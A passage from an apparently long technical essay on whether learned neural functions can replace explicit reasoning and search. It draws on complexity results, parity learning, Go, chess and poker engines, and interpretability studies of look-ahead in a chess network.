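The positions in their proof also look nothing like those in games between people. A huge white group is almost surrounded, and its only way out leads into a maze of narrow pipes that encodes a logical formula. The researchers concede that the result has no direct relevance to play from an empty board. A program can also beat a champion without playing perfectly.

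The theorem doesn't favor either side in the dispute between functions and models, because it applies to every method that runs in polynomial time. AlphaGo's search can't play perfectly on all boards in polynomial time, and neither can a professional. If the result counted against learned functions, it would count against hybrids just as much.

### Compiling knowledge in advance

The closest thing to a theory of Darwiche's question comes from his own field, knowledge compilation, which is amortization for logic. It converts a set of facts and rules, taking as long as necessary, into a form that allows questions to be answered quickly. Bart Selman and Henry Kautz investigated whether this is always possible in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (1996). Their questions are clauses, statements such as "the road is closed or the bridge is open", and the answer is whether the clause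 follows from the facts and rules.

They showed that some theories almost certainly have no compiled form that is both small and fast. The argument uses 3-SAT, a type of puzzle. Each puzzle has n variables that can be true or false and a list of constraints, each on three of the variables, such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every constraint. No one knows an efficient method, and finding one would prove that P equals NP.

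Selman and Kautz put all possible puzzles with n variables into a single theory. With 100 variables there are 1,293,600 possible constraints. Give each constraint Kᵢ its own switch sᵢ, and let the theory consist of all the rules

if sᵢ is on, then Kᵢ holds.

The theory is long but not outrageously so, since its length grows only like n³. To pose the puzzle that consists of K₂, K₅ and K₉, ask whether this clause follows from the theory:

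s₂ is off, or s₅ is off, or s₉ is off.

If it follows, the three switches can't all be on together, so the puzzle has no solution. If it doesn't follow, all three can be on together, and the values of the variables in that case solve the puzzle.

Suppose every theory had a compiled form of polynomial size that lets us answer clause questions in polynomial time. One compiled object would then quickly solve any of the 2^1,293,600 puzzles with 100 variables, even if compiling it had taken a billion years. For every n, there would be a polynomial-size circuit that solves 3-SAT with n variables, so every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits.

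Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if small circuits could solve every problem in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy consists of problems of the form "is there a move such that for every reply there is a move such that…", with one more alternation at each level. After a collapse, problems with any fixed number of alternations would be no harder than problems with two. Most theorists find that almost as hard to believe as P = NP.

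A trained network of practical size is also a small object that answers quickly, so the same argument applies to it. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, there are theories for which no polynomial-size network answers every clause question correctly. Marco Cadoli and colleagues later developed this into a general classification of problems by how much preparation helps when part of the input is known in advance.

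I think this is the best theoretical support for the view that reasoning needs explicit models, because it shows that a quick function can't, in general, do the reasoning. But a solver that works directly with the theory has no fast method for these questions either. Its advantage is that it can keep working on a hard question, while a single pass through a network has to stop. A language model that can write without a length limit shares some of that advantage.

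The result also concerns the worst case, and many useful theories compile well. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002), Darwiche and Pierre Marquis compared compiled forms by their size and by which questions can be answered quickly with each. Ordered binary decision diagrams, for example, make it easy to count solutions and to check whether two theories are equivalent. But they can be exponentially larger than DNNF, a form Darwiche developed that supports fewer operations but still allows clause questions to be answered quickly. In his 2018 article, Darwiche wanted a similar map for the functions behind cognition, covering their size, how learnable they are and how well they can be approximated. The circuit results for transformers are a start on mapping size.

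*Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025) presents a theorem in the opposite direction. If a polynomial-time algorithm can compute marginal probabilities (the chances of some events when the rest are unknown) for a class of distributions, then polynomial-size circuits for those distributions also exist. Van den Broeck jokes on the slide that people who wanted reasoning algorithms got "another lousy feedforward neural network".

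One can unroll any program that runs for t steps into a circuit with not many more than t gates. The circuit may be too deep to fit into a transformer's layers. Still, if an explicit method is reliably fast on a task, a reasonably compact function for that task must exist, so size is a serious obstacle mainly where explicit reasoning is also slow.

### Small functions that training misses

Whether anyone can find the function is a separate problem, and parity shows this most clearly. Choose a secret subset S of n bits. The answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1, and 0 otherwise. If s is the number of 1s in S, then

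y = max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3) + …

is the right answer. This extends the earlier two-bit network, with one unit for each bit in S.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah explained why training fails to find it in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), the paper behind the talk that Darwiche mentions. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of S is simply the product of the bits in S, and call this product χ_S(x). Let p(x) be the network's output and g(x) the rate at which the output changes with one particular parameter. If the error is ½(p − χ_S)², the gradient for that parameter is

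E[(p − χ_S) g] = E[p g] − E[χ_S g]

where E is the average over all inputs. The first term is the same for every S, so everything the gradient reveals about the secret is in the second. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, which means that they behave like perpendicular directions in space. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

Σ_S E[χ_S g]² ≤ E[g²]

with the sum running over all 2ⁿ subsets. The average of the squared terms is therefore at most E[g²]/2ⁿ. For a typical S, the useful part of the gradient is smaller than g by a factor of about 2^(n/2), which is 32,768 for 30 bits and about 10¹⁵ for 100 bits.

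Training estimates the gradient from a sample, and the random error of an average over m examples shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Detecting the useful part of the gradient takes around 2ⁿ examples for n bits, which is about a billion for 30 bits and 10³⁰ for 100. In experiments, networks with enough units to represent the answer made no visible progress beyond guessing when the input reached around 30 bits, almost exactly where Sutskever got stuck. Adding more units doesn't solve the problem, because the same bound holds for a network of any size.

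The secret is easy to find in another way, which is awkward for the function-based approach. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to S, so with slightly more than 100 examples one can solve for 100 bits by the elimination method taught in school. Learning the secret by gradient descent would take more examples than anyone could ever collect.

But a few wrong labels ruin the elimination method. Parity is also an extreme case, since partial information helps in most natural tasks. And if S has only three bits out of 100, there are 161,700 candidates and the signal is no longer too faint to learn from. Still, learning can also be hard for methods that don't use gradients. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that no efficient method can learn every function in TC⁰ from examples, as long as factoring large numbers is hard, because such functions can contain a cipher.

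Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that networks can learn parity efficiently if the training examples include intermediate results. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved the same for a one-layer transformer in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). This works because each step combines only two values. With 100 bits, there are 4,950 pairs to choose from instead of 10³⁰ subsets, so the gradient for a single step is large enough to detect.

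But whoever writes those steps must already know S. People have written out many such steps for school arithmetic and standard proofs, but far fewer for problems nobody has solved. The theorems therefore explain why training on worked solutions can be so effective, but give less reason to expect a network to discover the steps itself.

### A network that could have reasoned

A network that fails to learn parity is easy to spot, because it does no better than guessing. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang, Van den Broeck and colleagues found a failure that is harder to spot. Their problems consist of facts, simple rules and a question. For example, if Anna is tired and hungry, and anyone who is tired and hungry is grumpy, is Anna grumpy? The rules never use "not", and the hardest problems take six steps.

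They trained BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, to answer in one pass. First they proved that it was big enough, by describing weights that let each layer draw all the conclusions that follow directly from what the previous layers have established. With those weights, BERT's twelve layers could handle up to ten steps of reasoning. So a network of an already practical size could compute the right function.

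They then generated training problems by two methods. In the first, a program picked facts and rules at random and then worked out the answers. In the second, it decided which statements should be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Someone who had learned to reason would do equally well on problems from either method. Networks trained on problems from one method scored close to 100 percent on new problems from that method, but did worse on problems from the other. A network trained on problems from the second method did little better than guessing on some problems from the first.

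Zhang and colleagues traced part of this to shortcuts, such as using the number of rules in a problem to guess the answer. In this kind of logic, an extra rule can never make a true conclusion false, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely it is that any given statement follows, even in carefully built data. When they balanced the number of rules in the training data, the network did better on the other kind of problem. But there are many such clues, and balancing all of them at once is impractical.

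The study separates Darwiche's questions unusually well. The function was small enough, the training data were plentiful, and the network was accurate on test problems from the same source as its training data, but it had learned something other than the rules of logic. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a network reasons.

Zhang and colleagues also trained BERT on a mixture of both kinds of problem. It did well on both, but failed on a third, slightly altered kind. However, BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and two kinds of problem don't provide much variety. A defender of learned functions could reply that shortcuts that work on one source of problems tend to fail on the next, so with enough variety the actual rule becomes the easiest thing to learn. Lake and Baroni's network, which trained on a stream of changing languages, gives this reply some support.

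## Go, chess and other games played with and without search

A network is more likely to learn the actual rule from games than from a fixed set of logic problems. A program can play as many practice games as its computers allow, and a strong opponent will eventually reach positions where a shortcut fails. Researchers can also use ratings to measure how much search adds to the same network's playing strength.

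### How AlphaGo chose a move

For decades, game programs looked ahead with minimax and tried to check every move. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) recalls that researchers were upset in 2006 when Monte Carlo tree search introduced random sampling and deliberately ignored many moves. The new method worked much better in Go, but programs using it did not get past strong amateur level until AlphaGo combined it with neural networks.

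Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a 13-layer policy network on 30 million positions from expert games on an online Go server. On positions outside the training set, it picked the expert's move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system.

Imitating experts isn't quite the same as winning, so a copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The resulting network beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without any search, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength that ran 100,000 simulations before each move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11 percent against Pachi. So more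 than two years before Darwiche's article, a network alone could beat a program that searched a lot but judged positions crudely.

The value network was harder to train. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. Its error was 0.37 on new games, almost twice the 0.19 on its training games. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play, which brought the errors to 0.234 on new games and 0.226 on training games. One evaluation by the finished network was almost as accurate as playing the position out many times with the policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. This is another example of amortization, since a single pass through the network replaces many simulated games.

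The search builds a tree of positions over many rounds. In each round, the program starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. It adds this position and runs the policy network on it once to get a probability for each next move. Then it estimates who is winning. AlphaGo does this by averaging the value network's output with the result of one very fast game played to the end. Finally, the program updates the average estimate for each move that led to the new position. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

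On the way down, the program always follows the move with the highest score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule for AlphaGo Zero, the program's 2017 successor, which in slightly simpler notation is

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all the moves together, and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores.

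Suppose that c is 1 and the program has visited move A 59 times and move B 5 times. The averages are 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. The total is 64 visits, so √N is 8:

A: 0.50 + 0.6 × 8 / 60 = 0.58

B: 0.45 + 0.3 × 8 / 6 = 0.85

The program looks at B next because it has hardly examined B, even though A has the better average. If B's average stays at 0.45, the program returns to A after 14 more visits. If one of those visits finds a strong continuation, B's average rises and the program keeps exploring it. The network therefore determines where the search looks first, but the search results can outweigh the network's initial preference.

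AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had learned by playing itself. Silver and colleagues suspect that people consider a wider range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The best network for guiding a search may not be the best one for playing without it. This matters for all the comparisons that follow, because most strong game networks are trained to guide a search.

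### Training a network to copy its own search

AlphaGo Zero used no human games. Silver and colleagues gave it a single network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the expected result v, and started it from random play. In every position of every practice game, the program ran a search and recorded what share of the visits each move received. These shares, π, usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities. Training then made the following quantity as small as possible:

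(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, so the first part pulls v towards the actual result. The middle part pulls p towards π, and the last discourages very large parameters.

For example, suppose the network gives three reasonable moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a search of 1,600 rounds visits them 300, 1,200 and 100 times, π is about 0.19, 0.75 and 0.06. The middle part starts at 1.14 and reaches its minimum of 0.70 when the network's probabilities equal the search's. After enough training, the network picks the second move without search. The next search starts from this better guess and may find an even better move.

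The final version trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although human beginners learn them early. Ladders are long forced sequences, which should be hard to work out in one pass through the network.

In the 2017 tournament, the full program rated 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move each time, rated 3,055. AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, rated 3,144, only 89 points more than the network. The network's expected score against it is

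1 / (1 + 10^(89/400)) ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. Against the full program, 2,130 points higher, it is

1 / (1 + 10^(2130/400)) ≈ 1 / 211,000

The figure of 211,000 games has not been tested directly, because the formula derives it through a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. The gap is smaller against AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and was rated 3,739. The network alone should have scored about 2 percent against it.

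These numbers fit Darwiche's 2018 description of Go, but they don't rule out that a network of that size could play at 5,185. AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to copy a search that used the network itself. Whenever the network improved, the search improved too, so the network was always behind the search.

### What search adds to KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the strength of what was then KataGo's newest reliably rated network. Without search, the network's estimated rating is about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. With 8 playouts (rounds of tree search) per move, the estimate is 3,063, which would place it among the top 500 players in the world. With 512 playouts, it is 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human.

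The absolute figures depend on a long chain of comparisons, starting with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The researchers assumed that it would beat the world's best player, then rated 3,845, at least 90 percent of the time, which puts it at 4,245 or more. They derived KataGo's ratings from that figure through comparisons with several other programs. In one of these comparisons, the network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against an older KataGo network with 1,600 visits per move. If the 90 percent assumption is wrong, all of KataGo's ratings move up or down together.

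The gap of 1,762 points between no search and 512 playouts is more reliable, because it comes from games between versions of KataGo. With a gap that large, the version without search would be expected to win about 1 game in 25,000. In games against people on an online server, a slightly earlier network without search was about as strong as a top-100 European player, which roughly agrees with the lower figure. Even without search, KataGo may use several forward passes, averaging the network's outputs over up to eight rotated and reflected copies of the board.

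Later networks need less search to reach a given level. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) rates a network from December 2023 at 3,951 with 64 visits per move, just above 3,877, the highest rating any human had reached by then. Interpolating between the 2022 network's ratings at 8 and 512 playouts gives it about 3,780 with that much search, roughly 170 points lower. Different KataGo networks gain strength from added search at nearly the same rate, so the newer network might rate around 2,900 without search, though this is only a rough estimate. Networks also differ greatly in how much they achieve per pass. An experimental transformer in the same research needed 65,536 visits to rate 3,974.

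*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) compared KataGo's move probabilities without search to the results of its search after 100,000 visits. A strong 40-block network was closer to the search on average than an early 20-block one, but its largest disagreements were more extreme. The comparison used only one randomly chosen game for each network, so it is weak evidence at best. If this pattern holds more widely, better networks match the search in ordinary positions but still make bad moves in a few others, which is enough to lose a game of Go.

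In July 2026, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier networks. A transformer now tops its rating list, but those ratings come from games with hundreds of playouts per move. Nobody seems to have published a rating for the new networks without search, so the best direct estimate of how well a network alone plays Go, Darwiche's own test case, is four years old. KataGo's networks take up less than a gigabyte, far less than a single graphics card can hold. A much larger network trained specifically to play without search might do considerably better.

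### Chess in a single pass

More recently, Ruoss and colleagues trained chess networks on ratings from the Stockfish engine. For each legal move, the network outputs probabilities for 128 ranges of the player's winning chances, and the program plays the move with the highest average winning chance. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing a move takes about 30 passes through the network. The largest network solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3 percent of the puzzles started from a position in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

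This network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. If two players in the same pool had these ratings, the stronger would score about 97 percent against the weaker.

The network's ratings against people and against programs differ partly because they come from separate pools. People on Lichess rarely play against programs, so little keeps the two scales aligned. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that one of the network's weaknesses matters more against programs. When many moves are almost sure to win, its estimates for them barely differ, and it may move aimlessly without finishing the game. People usually resign in such positions, while many programs play on.

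Only the rating among programs can be used to compare play with and without search. The Chessformer figures in the table come from a later tournament, which used the 2,299 rating as its fixed reference point.

| Player | How it chose each move | Elo among programs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy network | One pass | 1,777 |
| AlphaZero's value network | One pass per legal move | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2,470 |
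| Leela's policy network | One pass | 2,292 |
| Leela's value network | One pass per legal move | 2,418 |
| Leela | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | One pass per legal move | 2,299 |
| Chessformer | One pass | 2,374 |
| Chessformer | One pass per legal move | 2,466 |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 1.5 seconds per position | 2,935 |

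Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Looking one move ahead at every legal move raised its rating by 126 points compared with a single pass through its network, and a tree search with 400 simulations added another 440. The tree search helps mainly because it follows a few lines of play deeply and uses the results to evaluate the current moves.

The network that learned from Stockfish was still rated 412 points below it, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9 percent against it. Size alone seemed unlikely to close the gap. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, but then doubling its size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues concluded that better designs might help more than larger networks.

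They were at least partly right. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts its attention to the way pieces move. In small test networks, this treatment of geometry added 83 rating points. The full network has 191 million parameters and is rated 2,374 when it makes one pass per move. The earlier network was rated 2,299, with more parameters and about fifty times the arithmetic per move. With one pass per legal move, the new network is rated 2,466.

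Leela's value network had already scored 2,418 in the earlier tournament, so calling 2,299 the earlier best slightly overstates the new network's improvement. But a similar Leela network scored only 2,168 in the later tournament, so differences of a hundred points between separate tournaments don't mean much.

In the later study, replacing an older Leela network with Chessformer raised Leela's rating by 278 points when it played from a single pass, and by a little over 100 when it used full search. The better network seems to have narrowed the gap between playing with and without search, as the strong version of the functions-suffice view predicts, though Monroe and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Draws may account for part of the narrowing. Search still improved play, and Leela with the new network won several tournaments that included Stockfish.

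*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a transformer using one pass per move won all five of its games against a person rated over 2100. Ignoring draws, a player rated 2300 would win all five games against a 2100 opponent about a quarter of the time, and players usually need a rating of 2500 to become grandmasters. Miłosz and colleagues prefer to call such networks masters, because the evidence for "grandmaster" comes from online blitz and games between programs.

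In August 2026, researchers tried to remove the handicap of training a network to imitate a search. They started from the released Chessformer network, let it play itself with one pass per move, and trained it on the results of those games. To stop it from settling on a single line of play, they penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising. After 2,000 training steps, the best version rated about 17 points above the original, with a margin of error of 8. It scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original. The researchers warn that picking the best of many versions exaggerates this small gain.

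The modest improvement gives only limited support to the idea that training for the wrong goal was holding these networks back. But 2,000 steps is a short run, and the network's size and design stayed the same. Another version, trained only on puzzles, solved more of them (96.8 percent instead of 93.9) but lost about 258 rating points, so high puzzle scores are a poor guide to overall strength.

Forced checkmates show more clearly where a single pass fails. The original network solved 99.9 percent of mates in one, 98.8 percent in two, 92.6 percent in three, 77.2 percent in four and 58.0 percent in five. It had to find every move of the solution, with a new pass each time. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the positions reached this way are about as hard as those in the mate-in-four set, the network must have found the first move in roughly 75 percent of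 the mates in five (58.0 / 77.2). The same reasoning gives 83 percent for mates in four and 94 percent for mates in three.

As the models-needed view would predict, a move chosen without search is less reliable when it begins a longer chain of dependent moves. Programs that search hardly have this problem with puzzles. Leela with 400 simulations solved 99.6 percent of the puzzles in Ruoss and colleagues' set, and Stockfish with 1.5 seconds per position solved all of them. But the network still finds the start of most five-move mates at once, which few people could do. Training by self-play raised its score on mates in four to about 81 percent.

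Programs that search have also improved. Stockfish's developers measured a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18, and version 17 had gained about as much over version 16, the one in the table.

### Training more in order to search less

A game-playing program can use computing power to train before a game or to search during it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style networks of many sizes on boards of up to 9 by 9 and tested them with different amounts of search. With ten times as much computing power for training, a program could reach the same strength using about one-fifteenth as much during play, down to a minimum of one evaluation per move.

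If the same rate held for KataGo, a network that played alone as well as the 2022 network did with 512 playouts would need about 200 times as much training, because

10^(log 512 / log 15) ≈ 10^2.3 ≈ 200

The 2022 network had taken at least 15,881 days of computing on a V100, a graphics card from 2017, so this comes to some 3.2 million days. Companies that train language models have clusters of 100,000 current chips, each perhaps ten times as fast as a V100, and such a cluster would need about three days. Nobody seems to have tried this, and a rate measured on small Hex boards may well not hold at that scale in Go.

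Jones's result concerns a fixed level of play. It suggests that, with enough training, a network can play champion-level Go in one pass, but not that search would stop helping, since adding search to the better network could make it stronger again. The result is therefore encouraging if Darwiche is asking whether a function can match a top professional. It is less so if the function has to match the best hybrid of network and search of its time, because the hybrid improves as the network does.

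### Games without search, and what search added later

Some of the best-known game programs of 2019 used no search while playing. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which both sides build armies and move them at the same time, and each sees only part of the map. It first learned by imitating human games, then trained in a league of programs that looked for each other's weaknesses. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported that it ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on the official ladder. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a team game that lasts about 45 minutes, and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 with a restricted choice of characters.

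These results are the most impressive successes of play without search, because the games require plans that take many minutes to carry out. But both networks had a memory that they updated at every step, so a decision could depend on thousands of earlier passes, and the results don't quite show that such plans fit into one pass. The results therefore fall somewhere between the strong and weak versions of the functions-suffice view. Both games are also fast, which leaves human players little time for deliberate reasoning.

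Search would have been hard to add to a StarCraft program in any case. In Go, the whole position is visible and the rules determine exactly what position each move produces. A StarCraft program would have to estimate what the opponent is doing out of sight and then simulate hundreds of units.

Hidden information causes a subtler problem in Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. A move's value depends on what it reveals. If a player attacks only with strong pieces, the opponent soon learns to run away from every attack, so a good player sometimes bluffs with weak ones. A search that considers only the actual position can't evaluate these moves properly, because that requires working out what the same player would have done with other pieces.

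DeepNash, which Julien Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2022, avoided the problem by not searching. It learned through self-play to approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It won 42 of 50 ranked Stratego games against experts on an online platform, which placed it third on the platform's all-time list. Ataraxos, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues presented in 2025, combines self-play with a search suited to hidden information. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human Stratego player, by a wide margin over 20 games. Ataraxos also had a better training method, so one can't credit the search with the whole improvement.

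Poker has a similar history. Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. It calculated a rough strategy for the whole game beforehand, then a more precise one during each hand for the situation that had come up. Brown said in a 2024 talk that letting a poker program search for 20 seconds had helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

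That exchange rate is far worse for learned functions than the one Jones found in Hex. But Libratus stored its prepared strategy in a large table, like Levesque's Book A. A neural network may do much better. In 2022 Enmin Zhao and colleagues described AlphaHoldem, a network that chooses each poker action in about 3 milliseconds without search. It beat a version of DeepStack, another program that searches during play. The poker results are therefore stronger evidence against large tables than against learned functions in general.

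### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), it was the first official series that anyone had won against the program under such conditions. Shin said he chose two stones because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", while three would have given him the advantage (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

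According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate while Shin was thinking.

KataGo's second move in the first game was an unusual corner approach that made a month of preparation useless, and Shin lost. In the second game, Shin followed a memorized sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board before the middle game began. Shin won that game by 4.5 points (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*) and the third by 11.5. Many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and some had suggested that a fair handicap would be as high as six stones.

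Three games are too few to establish the fair handicap. A player with a 40 percent chance of winning each game wins at least two of three about 35 percent of the time. Shin himself told The Korea Times that the result did not prove he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

The handicap may also make the human side look stronger than it is. Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Its search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, so the predicted reply to a trap tends to be the correct one. A strong human who is losing to a weaker player would set the trap anyway.

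The match isn't evidence about whether people or learned functions reason better, because KataGo combined its network with search throughout. It could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds. The match also ended eight days before KataGo's first official release with transformers.

The match suggests that a large rating gap can correspond to a small loss of points per move. By the 2024 estimates, even the older KataGo network with 4,096 visits per move rates about 5,120, roughly 1,250 points above the best human rating up to that time. The best human would have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of beating it in an even game. In the third game, Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, losing 7 points over some 110 moves, or about 0.06 points per move. Shin lost about 0.09 points per move in the second game and less than half a point per move even in the first, which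 went badly.

So a player who would lose practically every even game against the program can still come very close to its choices on a typical move. The same may be true of a network playing without search. Elo counts only wins and losses, and a small disadvantage on each move adds up over a whole game, so a gap of 1,762 Elo points doesn't mean that KataGo's network can hardly play Go without search. Whether the network is a "reasonable approximation" in Darwiche's sense depends partly on whether one measures games won or points on the board.

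## Whether networks that play without search look ahead internally

Ratings measure how well a network plays without search, but not how it chooses its moves. The contrast between functions and models assumes that a function fitted to data contains nothing like a model. This is true enough of a curve fitted to a few dozen measurements of a balloon, but much less obvious for a network with a hundred million parameters that plays master-level chess in a single pass. Such a network might contain many rules of thumb, or it might have learned to work out what will happen next.

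To find out whether a network looks ahead when it chooses a move, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Good moves and written explanations aren't enough evidence. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play on a three-by-three board. In one position with a single O and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, but still chose an optimal move.

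### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small function that researchers fit to a trained network's activations to find out what information they contain. The simplest kind gives each possible answer k a score

score(k) = w_k · g

where g is a list of activations and w_k is a list of fitted weights, one for each activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe's answer is the k with the highest score. If the answers are right on new positions, the activations must contain the information in a form that is easy to read. A powerful probe could work out the answer for itself, so researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes fitted to an untrained network.

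A probe can't show that the network uses the information it finds. For example, a probe might recover the number of pieces left on the board from a chess network's activations, even if that number never affects a move.

Activation patching tests whether the information matters. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, such as one with a pawn removed. Then they rerun the original position, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with those from the altered copy and let the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, that place held information that the output depends on. They usually measure the drop in the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. A drop of 1.5 lowers the move's probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. A related test, ablation, sets activations to zero instead.

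### The third move

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, applied these methods to a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores about a particular square. From 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move, they removed those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500.

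In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. These studies count each player's moves separately, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight sacrifice.

Across the puzzles, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce that move's probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues compared this effect with that of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered. Patching the most influential of these 61 squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

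The network has 360 attention heads, each of which moves information between squares according to a 64-by-64 table of weights. In one head, a single entry in the table often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero, one of about 1.5 million such entries in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries in the same table had much less effect. A probe identified the third move's landing square in 92 percent of puzzles, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

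This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary play, because Jenner and colleagues picked hard puzzles that the network had solved. Their selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47 percent of the original set, and the effects were weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere. The researchers followed only the winning line, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several lines, as a search program does.

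*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and the seventh move appeared to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two first moves that were about equally good. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so it seems to weigh alternatives.

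However, which parts of the network mattered depended on the pattern of squares involved and on whether the line ended in checkmate, whereas a search program uses the same procedure for every line. A collection of specialized mechanisms could be messy planning or very good pattern recognition, and Cruz says these experiments can't show which.

### Winning moves that the last layers reject

A network may look ahead internally without that look-ahead deciding its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would play if it stopped after each layer. They left out what the later layers add and passed the result to the network's output stage. In a tournament between these versions, the one that stopped after the first layer rated 609, the one that stopped after the eleventh rated 1,082, and the full network rated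 2,268.

In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first, but the full network played a different move. Using Jenner and colleagues' difficulty criteria, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

The middle layers may have found the solutions to some of the forgotten puzzles by luck, without looking ahead, because they favour aggressive moves and the solutions are mostly checks and captures. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified it in up to 79 percent of cases, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Apparently the network was still looking ahead, but its last layers overrode the result.

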